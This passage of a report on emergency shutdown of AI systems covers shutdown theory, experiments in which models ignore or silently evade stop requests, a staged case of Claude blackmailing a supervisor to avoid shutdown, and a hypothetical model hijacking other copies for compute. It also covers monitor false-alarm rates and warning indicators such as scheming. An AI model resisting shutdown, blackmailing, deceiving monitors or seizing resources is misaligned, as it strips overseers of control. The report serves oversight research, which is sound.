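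Tampering usually takes time and effort, and the third theorem allows for this. It assumes the same three conditions as the second, and that the agent cares only about how much it achieves at each step and when shutdown comes. Suppose an agent is patient enough to give up 50 facts now for 101 facts at the next step. If it also doesn't care whether it spends one extra step finding nothing before a shutdown, it will give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would make it lose the 101. The more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to influence the button. This is a problem for designers because patience also makes an agent useful.

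The theorems show which conditions a designer has to break, not that every capable AI system will resist shutdown. The obvious candidate is the last condition on the list, which developers could break by training an agent to dislike tampering. Thornley doubts this would be reliable, because the agent might learn to avoid only the kinds of tampering it encountered in training, or its dislike might be too weak to outweigh an unusually large gain.

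Thorstad thinks this underrates what a request to stop can do. A dog may want to eat something disgusting and still drop it when its owner asks. Similarly, a person's request gives an agent evidence that continuing could be harmful, and an agent that cares about people's wishes has a further reason to comply. Thorstad and Thornley disagree mainly about how far we can trust training to produce an agent like that. Thorstad's argument is a reason to expect less resistance, but it doesn't give an operator a way to check, before an emergency, whether a particular agent would comply.

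Thornley proposes giving up completeness. The agent would still prefer better runs to worse ones of the same length, but it would have no preference between runs of different lengths, and so no reason to prolong its operation. Thorstad reports that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in simple grid games to come close to this ideal. He objects that such agents perform worse, because they choose at random between a short game and a longer one in which they could collect more coins. That loss seems acceptable when people, not the agent, decide how long it should run.

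### What happened when researchers tried it

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned each model that asking for the next problem would trigger its shutdown. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

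Clearer instructions made the models much less likely to resist shutdown. When the researchers told them to comply, the rate of resistance fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent when the instruction explained that shutdown mattered even if it interrupted the task. It fell to 2 per cent only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

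Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about what to do. When they told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, by carrying on to the next problem, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the researchers told the models they would be wiped out and replaced by a more capable system. If the models had been trying to preserve themselves, this should have made them resist more.

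These results are good evidence that confusion caused much of the resistance. Such resistance could still do harm, because orders given in an emergency may also be unclear. Thorstad notes that most of the 13 models showed little sign of a general tendency to resist, and that the results come from a single task in which nothing serious was at stake.

### Tests of 2026 models

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested a wider range of situations. They inserted a request to stop into records of software work and asked a model to respond. They used 50 tasks from each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and 50 recorded sessions with real developers. They tested seven models with six versions of the request at ten positions in each record, for a total of 63,000 trials.

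When the models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from the authorised operator, they failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of trials on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent in the developer sessions.

A smaller test used the same requests without signatures. In another, Biyani and colleagues hid an unauthorised request to stop in data that the model read while working. The right response was to carry on. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

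| Model | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no signature check | Stopped for a hidden request, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Without signatures, the models that obeyed most readily were also the easiest for an outsider to stop. Fable 5 almost never obeyed a hidden request, but it failed to comply with 23 per cent of the genuine ones. The signature check removed those failures. For an agent to obey real orders and ignore fake ones, its operator therefore has to give it a way to tell them apart.

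The wording of the stop order also mattered. Without signatures, agents failed to stop 21 per cent of the time on SWE-bench and 31 per cent on Terminal-Bench when the order came with a warning that they had nearly used up their computing budget. They failed to stop only 1 and 3 per cent of the time when a "human overseer" requested an emergency halt. Some models hurried in response to the budget warning. Kimi K3, for example, wrote that it needed "to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

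Confusion doesn't explain all the failures. In the developer sessions, 61 per cent of the non-compliant responses came after the model had checked the signature and received confirmation that it was genuine. Some models then wrote that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. A model's explanation may not be its real reason, but this looks more like putting the task first than trying to survive, as the coffee example would lead us to expect. Clearer wording can fix a misunderstanding, but it may not help when a system understands the order and still gives its task priority.

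Many models continued the task without saying that they were refusing. This accounted for 77 per cent of the non-compliant responses in the tests without signatures. An operator who watches only for explicit refusals would miss these cases.

The low rates with signatures are encouraging, but the trials measured only how a model replied to a request while its commands were blocked. They did not test whether a running process ended, and all the tasks involved software. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test, although AI judges found the developer sessions about as realistic as genuine transcripts.

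Above all, the trials in *ShutdownMod* began after the shutdown request had arrived, so a system that kept its operator from sending one would have scored perfectly. Thorstad describes an experiment with fictional emails in which Anthropic's Claude 4 learned that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. We can't infer from one staged case how common such behaviour is, but the trials would not have detected it.

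### Testing the two kinds of stop separately

A stop that needs the system's cooperation can fail because the system misunderstands the order, doubts it or puts its task first. A forced stop, such as ending the agent's processes, can fail because responders miss a copy of the agent or one of its credentials. Success with one kind of stop is therefore weak evidence that the other would work. A drill that combines them can mislead, because if the agent halts when asked, nobody learns whether the forced stop would have worked.

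To test whether an AI system cooperates with stop requests, an operator can send genuine and forged requests at many points during its ordinary work and count how often it ignores a genuine one or obeys a forged one. To test the forced stop, the operator should use a harmless program that ignores every order, and stop it without sending a request.

Asking an agent to stop before forcing it to can still be worthwhile, since a cooperative agent may be able to finish a database update and leave things in a safe state. But the request needs a short deadline that leaves enough of the time budget to force a stop. Even a very obedient model needs that backup when there are many copies of it. If each of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board in the Hugging Face incident had a 0.3 per cent chance of ignoring a stop request, we would expect three or four to carry on.

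## What evidence should trigger an intervention?

An operator that can stop an AI system still has to decide how much suspicion justifies stopping it. A needless stop can disrupt hospitals and companies that depend on the system, but waiting for proof may leave no time to act. The operator can set this threshold in advance by defining a trigger.

### How likely must the danger be?

Suppose a system is dangerous with probability *p*. Let *C* be the cost of a stop that turns out to be needless, and *L* the loss that a needed stop prevents. If the operator stops the system, it wastes *C* whenever the system was harmless, which comes to (1 − *p*)*C* on average. If it lets the system run, it loses *L* whenever the system was dangerous, or *pL* on average. Stopping is the better choice when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which simplifies to:

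*p > C / (C + L)*

If a needless stop does 1 unit of harm (*C*) and a needed stop prevents 99 units (*L*), the operator should stop the system once the probability of danger exceeds 1 per cent. At exactly 1 per cent, 99 in every 100 stops would be needless on average, and together they would do as much harm as the one needed stop prevents.

*L* includes only the harm that a stop would prevent. If half of all stops fail, *L* drops to 49.5 and the threshold rises to about 2 per cent. *C*, the harm done by a needless stop, depends on who is using the system. The run that OpenAI's staff let continue on 27 June was an internal test, so pausing it would have done much less harm than withdrawing a public model. If *C* is 10 instead of 1 and *L* is still 99, the threshold rises to about 9 per cent.

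One objection is that nobody knows these numbers. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* explains that the usual methods of estimating risk don't work for loss of control because there is no agreed way to break it into steps, no catastrophic case has occurred, and tests of how models tend to behave are still immature.

The formula is still useful because it can be worked backwards, from a threshold to the ratio it implies between the harm and a needless stop. A company that won't stop a system until danger is 50 per cent likely is treating the harm as no worse than a needless stop. A threshold of 5 per cent implies that the harm is 19 times as bad. People can judge whether such a ratio is reasonable even if they can't estimate the harm exactly.

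### Why most alarms are false

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms when danger is rare. Suppose that one run in 10,000 is dangerous, and that a monitor catches 95 per cent of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. A second check also catches 95 per cent of dangerous runs but wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones. This is what happens in a million runs if the two checks make their mistakes independently:

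| | Dangerous runs | Harmless runs | Share that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the monitor | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Flagged by both checks | about 90 | about 500 | 15% |

A flag from the monitor alone means a 0.9 per cent chance of danger, just below the 1 per cent threshold. If the operator stopped every flagged run, it would spend 9,999 on needless stops to prevent losses of 9,405. If it stopped only the runs that the second check also flagged, it would spend only about 500 to prevent losses of about 8,900. But it would miss about 10 of the 100 dangerous runs instead of 5.

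Making the monitor more sensitive would barely change the probability that a flagged run is dangerous. Even if the monitor caught every dangerous run, that probability would be 1 per cent. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent instead would raise it to almost 9 per cent.

The second check also takes time. If it is slow and the possible harm is very large, it is better to stop a flagged run first and check afterwards. Suppose the check finishes too late in half of the dangerous runs. When *L* is 99, waiting for the check is still better than stopping every flagged run. But if the harm is ten times as large, stopping every flagged run has a net benefit of about 84,000, compared with about 44,000 for waiting.

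These figures are much too optimistic if the checks are not independent. Two language models that read the same transcript may both flag the same harmless behaviour. If the second check repeated half of the monitor's false alarms, about 5,000 harmless runs would be flagged by both, and a run with two flags would have a less than 2 per cent chance of being dangerous. If it repeated all of them, the second flag would add no information. The checks can also miss the same dangerous runs, for example when an agent has falsified a log they both use. A second check is therefore more useful if it uses different evidence, such as network traffic. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches* warns that everyday working practices can gradually erode the independence of safeguards, so measuring it once isn't enough.

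The probability that a flagged run is dangerous also depends on how common dangerous runs are. After OpenAI discovered the compromised server on 5 July, it had no reason to think that only one run in 10,000 was dangerous. If one in 100 was, a single flag from the same monitor would mean a 49 per cent chance that the run was dangerous. A company should therefore require less evidence to intervene after a confirmed incident than before it.

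In 2026, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed these, and the search found four incidents, all of which Anthropic already knew about. We can't calculate a false alarm rate from the first scan because it looked for internet access, not danger. But a second check may have to handle this much material, and no team of people could read 9.2 million transcripts within an hour.

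Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the same trade-off in the company's biology safeguards. In a reply that Zvi reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he writes that even after months of work on the classifiers, missing very few dangerous requests means blocking a significant number of harmless ones. He considers this the right choice for bioweapons, where the possible loss is enormous.

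### Testing criteria on real incidents

A trigger also has to specify what counts as a sign of danger. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, drew up eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response:

1. *Cause.* Did AI contribute to the incident?
2. *Scope.* Do existing rules exclude this field, as some do for military uses?
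3. *Immediate escalation.* Did AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone copy model weights out of the developer's control, or did the developer lose control of the system? Any of these is enough, even if no harm has occurred.
4. *Pattern.* Does the incident have the same root cause as earlier ones? If so, assess them together.
5. *Harm.* Is it of a recognised kind, and is it severe or catastrophic?
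6. *Spread.* Does containing it require several countries to work together?
7. *Irreversibility.* Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. *Near miss.* Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that exists elsewhere?

They then worked through ten documented incidents and asked what the criteria would have led people to do.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-sponsored hacking with Claude Code; sexualised deepfakes made with Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; disinformation planted in AI training data |
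| Alert others | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; an agent that publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its code |
| Discard | An alleged ricin plot; military targeting; a failure to pass on warning signs before a school shooting |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe incidents in which AI's role was clear, and less well for harm that accumulates. At the peak, people were making about 6,700 deepfakes an hour with Grok. A single image might score only 2 or 3 for severity, on a scale where 4 is severe, so the criteria covered this case only because the fourth criterion groups related incidents. Even then, neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any one category of harm. Both scored 3 in several categories, but the scale has no way to add these scores up, so escalating them depended partly on the assessors' judgement.

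The school shooting shows a different weakness in the criteria. OpenAI's systems had flagged violent conversations with the future attacker, and the company allegedly didn't alert the authorities. The criteria exclude the case because AI didn't cause the attack. That makes sense for classifying AI incidents, but it leaves out evidence of danger that an AI company held and apparently nobody outside received.

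Ten incidents are too few to show how often the criteria fail, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some cases differently. Because they chose incidents that were already known, the test can show what the criteria miss but not how many harmless events they would flag. Judging by the base-rate example, such false alarms could be the larger problem. The test also does not measure speed. Gomez and colleagues considered including the delay before detection but left it out because it depends on the monitoring, not the incident.

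### Waiting for harm or acting on signs of danger

Most legal triggers require harm to have occurred. According to Gomez and colleagues, all four kinds of serious incident in the EU AI Act do, with a partial exception for violations of fundamental rights. Under California's SB 53, the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. SB 53's provision on models that deceive their developers is the only trigger Gomez and colleagues found in the two laws that clearly works without confirmed harm.

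Waiting for harm produces few false alarms, but it lowers *L* as it raises *p*. If an agent is attacking ten hospitals one after another, stopping it after the first attack can still protect the other nine. But once someone has copied a model's weights to an unknown computer, stopping the original prevents very little, even if everyone is certain that the theft took place.

Public health authorities already act on certain signs without waiting for the damage. Under the World Health Organization's rules, a country must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS or a new human influenza. Gomez and colleagues would treat an AI incident the same way when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and the harm it leads to. The last condition often holds for AI. A developer may see that its model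 helped someone with a weapon but be unable to find out what that person did next.

A sign of danger that is always present makes a poor trigger. OpenAI estimates that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, so an emergency response triggered by that alone would never end. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying financial regulators, who have firms monitor fraud losses against a normal level and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. A company could do the same for agents' failed attempts to use forbidden tools, since a few may occur every day and a sudden jump would be much stronger evidence of danger. But this requires an agreed definition of what to count and enough data to establish what is normal, and Gomez and colleagues found that both are lacking for many kinds of AI harm.

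### Seven warning indicators

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank in the United States, has proposed a list of signs specifically for loss of control. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, borrow a method that intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to anticipate attacks. An *indicator* is something to watch for, such as troops massing at a border, and an *indication* is evidence that it is happening. They propose seven indicators for AI:

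| Indicator | What people might observe |
|---|---|
| Scheming (secretly pursuing a goal its developers did not intend) | Missing or inconsistent records of the model's reasoning |
| Manipulation | Behaviour adapted to how easily a person can be influenced |
| Deception | Different answers under test and in real use |
| Self-preservation | Hidden errors, or resistance to being switched off |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Unexpected network connections or unusual requests for permissions |
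| Goal misgeneralisation (learning the wrong goal in training) | Success at a task by harmful or unintended means |
| Drift (gradual loss of good behaviour) | Changes to the model that nobody logged |

These indicators differ greatly in how useful they are within an hour. A program can detect an unexpected network connection immediately. Researchers may need weeks to establish that a model is scheming, because they have to infer its aims from records that may be incomplete. Drift is slow by definition. Unauthorised resource acquisition and attempts to disable a stop mechanism are therefore the best candidates for emergency triggers.

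Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also define warning levels from 0, where nobody has observed any signs, to 5, where control has broken down and large-scale harm is occurring. At level 1, signs appear only in research, and by level 3 they form consistent patterns across several real deployments.

Level 4 is harder to apply because its description doesn't make clear whether meeting one of its conditions is enough. The conditions include widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, evidence of strategic concealment and measurable harm. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues find three indicators in the case of the coding assistant that wiped a company's database and then created false records. If one condition is enough, that case alone would put the world at level 4, "severe". Stix and colleagues put the same kind of accident in their mildest category.

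The levels are also meant to describe the general state of AI risk, and they don't specify what an incident lead should do about a particular agent. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that at the highest levels, there may be too little time after detection to contain the system. By level 4, it may already be in wide use.

### How nuclear plants classify emergencies

Nuclear plants have a more precise system. During the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the plant took almost three hours to declare a site emergency. The United States then introduced four standard emergency classes, and each plant now has a list of conditions that trigger each class. One such condition is loss of electrical power, because a reactor's fuel needs cooling even after the reactor has shut down.

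| Emergency class | Example of a condition |
|---|---|
| Unusual event | The plant has had no power from the grid for 15 minutes |
| Alert | Safety equipment has had only one remaining source of power for 15 minutes |
| Site area emergency | Safety equipment has had no power from the grid or the plant's own generators for 15 minutes |
| General emergency | The loss of all power is prolonged and threatens the cooling of the fuel |

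The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires a nuclear plant to be able to assess, classify and declare an emergency within 15 minutes after its instruments show that a condition for one has been met. Operators may not treat those minutes as a grace period to fix the fault and avoid a declaration. After declaring an emergency, they have another 15 minutes to notify state and local authorities. The declaration doesn't shut down the reactor, which has separate protection systems, but it starts the response by people inside and outside the plant.

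An AI company could copy the time limit now. The invented company with a 60-minute time budget needed 80 minutes to respond, including 45 to verify the danger and decide. If it had to finish both steps in 15 minutes, it would need only 50. But the 15 minutes can't start until the evidence reaches someone. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches* found a 30-minute monitoring delay in public material on AI companies' controls, and questions whether that is short enough given how fast agents act. A delay that long would put the same company over its 60-minute budget again.

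The conditions are harder to copy. Engineers know how a reactor heats up without cooling and can calculate how long the fuel will last, but nobody can calculate how many messages AI agents must exchange before they attack another company. An AI agent might also read the emergency plan and learn to stay below a threshold, which a reactor can't do. And a plant's design changes slowly, while a new model or tool can make an AI company's thresholds obsolete within months.

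There is also no agreement about who sets the conditions for intervening in AI. A nuclear plant must agree on its conditions with state and local authorities, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approves them. Anthropic and the US government had no such agreement in June 2026. Gomez and colleagues warn that better triggers won't help unless people first agree on definitions and arrange to collect the necessary data.

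Part of the nuclear system might work for AI even without a good theory of how models behave. Plants also classify emergencies by how many of the three barriers between the fuel and the public have failed: the metal casing around the fuel, the cooling system and the containment building. An AI company could count failures of its own barriers: the isolation of its test environment, its control over credentials and the integrity of its logs. Responders don't need to know why an agent broke through two of these to recognise that the situation is more serious than if it had broken through one.

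### Who can see the evidence?

Most early signs of danger are visible only to the company that runs the system. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry" and point out that AI developers also have the least incentive to report what they see. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI had the records of its agents' actions while Hugging Face saw the damage.

Outside evaluators can reduce this problem if they have enough access. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) was unlikely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They were not confident that Anthropic's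 methods would reveal a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues had narrow access even for this review. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and the company had the right to veto publication of their review or redact any part of it. They report that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions.

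A second review shows that people can disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed even with much more data. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning of automated AI research. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it assessed. That delay may be acceptable for a risk that grows over months, but it is far too long for an emergency.

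Since October, six METR employees have had Anthropic hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing the report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

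These terms came out of a dispute. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what outside evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. The companies also choose their own evaluators. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should be able to see or how they should report it.

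There are good reasons to keep some evidence secret. Anthropic heavily redacted a METR report on the speed of Anthropic's research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the details would show others how to go faster, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a much weaker reason to withhold the evidence from evaluators who keep it confidential.

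Evaluators could be most useful before an emergency, by measuring how often a company's monitor misses dangerous runs and raises false alarms, and by testing whether its second check is independent. Outsiders need these results to judge whether a trigger is set sensibly. Companies have already shared some of the necessary material. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning.

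Preparing evidence for outsiders can also reveal what a company has overlooked. Anthropic's first search for incidents of unauthorised access covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while assembling material to share with METR, the company found transcripts of a fourth, which had taken place in January.

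## How much should be stopped, and when may it restart?

When the evidence meets a trigger condition, the operator of an AI system still has to decide how much to stop. Shutting a model down for everyone may be excessive if the problem is limited to one user or tool. A graduated response lets the operator choose among interventions ranked from least to most forceful.

O'Brien, Ee and Williams proposed an early version for AI in *Deployment Corrections* (2023). They expected some dangers to appear only after a model's release and wanted to make it easier for companies to act by giving them options short of full withdrawal. The steps below are based mainly on their list.

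| Step | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle | Cap the number of requests per hour | Does little against a single irreversible act |
| Restrict a capability | Block web access, or filter out code that looks like malware | The system may have another route to the same result |
| Suspend some users | Close certain accounts, or serve only an approved list | Attackers may take over approved accounts |
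| Return to an earlier model | Switch customers to last year's version | The earlier model may have the same flaw |
| Suspend | Withdraw the model from everyone, ready to resume | Everyone who depends on it loses the service |
| Shut down | End every running copy, and perhaps delete the model | Deletion is permanent and destroys evidence |

A company can combine these steps. In one hypothetical case, journalists discover that agents based on a company's model are helping to destabilise a small country's government. The company caps requests for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. In another, attackers get around a model's filters faster than its developer can repair them. The developer considers keeping the model available to approved customers but withdraws it from everyone, because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts. These steps require the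 company to control access to its model, so O'Brien and colleagues exclude models whose weights are public.

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) made deployment corrections part of a wider set of defences, supported by thresholds and continuous logging. With agents, past actions may also need undoing. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) includes a rollback, which returns an agent to a saved state and reverses its actions since then where possible. *The Controllability Trap* (2026) proposes five levels of response for military agents, based on a score for how well people control them. When the score falls below 0.4, a separate program removes some of the agent's tools, so the restriction doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. The AI Kill Switch Act, proposed in Congress, would require some developers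 to be able to throttle, suspend and shut down their systems, according to TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*.

### Circuit-breakers and escalation

Gruetzemacher argues that accidental and adversarial loss of control need different responses. In this framework, the response to accidents should be *circuit-breakers*, automatic measures like the halts that stock exchanges impose when prices fall sharply. They take effect immediately, isolate systems that are driving one another out of control, and are easy to reset. The response to an adversarial system should be *escalation*, in which people deliberately authorise stronger and stronger measures and keep each in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

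Both kinds of response come in three classes of severity:

| Class | Circuit-breakers for accidents | Escalation against an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 0: at most one data centre's infrastructure | Automatic kill switches, isolation, checkpoints where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, using other AI systems against it |
| 1: significant restrictions on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks | Shutting down networks, denying computing power, an international response |
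| 2: widespread shutdown of infrastructure | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down power and production, despite catastrophic damage |

All six steps in the first table belong to Class 0 if the developer can carry them out alone, so the classes are more useful to a government planning for a catastrophe than to a company choosing between a throttle and a suspension. Gruetzemacher warns that circuit-breakers are generally unsuitable for Class 2 because a false alarm would do so much damage.

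Gruetzemacher suggests moving to a higher class when the incident's damage exceeds roughly what the stronger response would cause. This rules out blacking out a region to stop a minor fraud. But, as in the previous section, officials should count the harm the response can still prevent, not only the damage already done.

### When nobody knows which kind it is

Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the framework does not explain how responders would tell whether an incident was an accident or the work of an adversary. One of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases shows why the distinction matters.

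Between 1 and 2 a.m., about 15 per cent of a model's answers have nothing to do with what users asked. Over the next hour, the share doubles. An automatic limit cuts off everyone except a small group of essential customers, who keep receiving unrelated answers. By 5 a.m., the security team has found that something is replacing customers' requests with requests about biology, and concludes that there has been a hack. The company's leaders are asleep, so the team's head shuts the model down. The team later discovers that the model itself was responsible. A user had asked one copy to develop a universal antiviral, and that copy had hijacked requests to other copies to get more computing power.

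At 3 a.m., the cause could have been a software fault, an outside attacker or an adversarial system. If the team had assumed a fault, it might have reset the service quickly and let the hijacking resume. Assuming an adversary and waiting for authorisation might have let a simple fault go on doing damage.

The team doesn't need to settle the question before the first stop. It can act as quickly as a circuit-breaker would, then keep the stop in place, as in an escalation, until someone has explained the cause. This makes the outage longer when the cause turns out to be harmless. OpenAI did the opposite when it resumed its evaluations on 7 July 2026.

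The case also shows a weakness in approved lists, because the essential customers stayed connected to the faulty model when they most needed a different system.

### When stopping does harm

Gruetzemacher wants circuit-breakers to disconnect a system by default if something compromises the breaker. That works only if disconnection leaves things in a safe state.

On 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. Hand brakes and air brakes together held the train, and the air brakes needed a running locomotive. That night the locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel, and its electrical breakers were switched off as the railway's instructions required. The air brakes then lost pressure, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died. As Perez explains, regulators responded with new rules for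 securing a train after it has stopped.

A *sequenced* stop avoids this kind of harm by shutting things down in a set order, as operators do in a chemical plant. An AI agent at a bank may need one too. If the agent transfers money by taking it from one account and then adding it to another, halting it between the two steps leaves the money missing from both. A safer order is to refuse new transfers, complete or reverse those under way, cancel scheduled jobs and then end the agent's processes. This takes time, so the bank could also prepare an immediate stop, reserved for when the agent is doing more damage than a half-finished transfer would. Machinery standards similarly distinguish an immediate cut of power from a controlled stop.

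In a *networked* stop, halting one part affects others. When a train broke down on London's Metropolitan Railway in 1898, the guard had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, placing small explosive charges on the rail to warn the next driver. A driver who heard one had to stop and then proceed cautiously. If no further signal followed, the driver had to assume there was danger.

Software that depends on an AI model needs a similar rule. Suppose a hospital uses a model to warn doctors about dangerous drug combinations. If the model stops and the prescribing software treats the absence of a warning as approval, doctors lose a safety check without knowing it. The software should alert the doctor that the prescription has not been checked.

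People also need to know that a stop is under way. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm but saw little or no response. They couldn't open the doors, and about thirteen climbed out onto the track. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that a company withdrawing a model contact safety-critical customers first, so that they can switch to something else.

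### What hospitals, banks and companies can fall back on

A fallback may be an earlier model, ordinary software or people, and each can fail. An earlier model may accept only shorter requests than the newer one. It may also share the newer model's problem, so in the antiviral case the company refused to bring back any earlier version until it had checked for the same behaviour. Another company's model may not have enough capacity if thousands of customers switch to it at once.

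Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities be legally required to maintain a minimum service (such as sorting patients by urgency, authorising payments or supplying water) during an AI interruption. None of the American continuity rules Perez examined for health care, banking and the electricity grid requires an organisation to be able to provide its service without AI.

A fallback that maintains a minimum service is more realistic than one that maintains full service. If a hospital's model sorts 600 patient messages a day and its nurses can sort 200 by hand, the plan has to specify which 200 they read first. The nurses also need practice, or they may lose the ability to sort messages by hand. For some uses, no fallback is good enough. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, and suggest that it may be safer to limit AI's role in such cases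 from the start.

### Stopping too much or too little

An unnecessary stop can do harm that lasts long after it ends. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig disaster in 2010, the US government banned deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the ban for treating every deepwater rig as though it were as dangerous as the one that had failed, but the government issued a new ban with the same effect. Perez cites figures of roughly 60,000 lost jobs and a 71 per cent fall in deepwater permits, although the oil spill itself may explain some of this.

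AI companies similarly worry that customers may leave for a less careful competitor, and that in some industries an interruption could kill people. Nikki Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith, told TechTarget that controls for stopping an AI system are costly to build and that existing systems don't necessarily have them. But Bhargava also said that some business customers are asking for such controls in their contracts so that they can stop a supplier's system if it goes wrong.

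Stopping too little can also be expensive. In 2012, a fault in trading software cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in less than an hour.

A graduated response can reduce both errors. Suppose a throttle does 1 unit of harm if needless and prevents 60 if needed, while a shutdown does 20 if needless and prevents 99 if needed. Weighing these figures as in the previous section gives the following thresholds.

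| Probability of danger | Best choice if the company can only shut down | Best choice if it can also throttle |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.6% | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| 1.6% to 17% | Do nothing | Throttle |
| 17% to 33% | Shut down | Throttle |
| Above 33% | Shut down | Shut down |

The throttle lets the company act on weaker evidence, but it also raises the threshold for a shutdown. A shutdown prevents 39 more units of harm than a throttle if it is needed, but causes 19 more if it is not. It is therefore the better choice only when the probability that it is needed exceeds 19/(19 + 39), or about 33 per cent.

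These thresholds depend on the kind of danger and on the fallbacks available. If the threat is a single irreversible payment, a throttle might prevent only 5 units of harm and would almost never be the best choice. If fallbacks cut the harm of a needless shutdown from 20 units to 5, shutting down becomes the best choice above about 9 per cent. The business-continuity objection is therefore a stronger argument for preparing fallbacks than against being able to stop. Gruetzemacher similarly argues that national leaders are more likely to authorise a drastic stop if they expect their country to cope with it.

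Stopping a system also becomes more disruptive as more people depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many others had built products on them. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will become less willing to withdraw models that are part of many other products.

### What a restart rule needs

Stopping a system shouldn't destroy the evidence the company needs to investigate the incident. Cutting the power may corrupt the logs, so the company should continuously copy them to a place the system can't reach. It should also preserve the weights under tight security, because investigators may need to run the model again in isolation. If the company decides to delete the model, it should do so only after the investigation.

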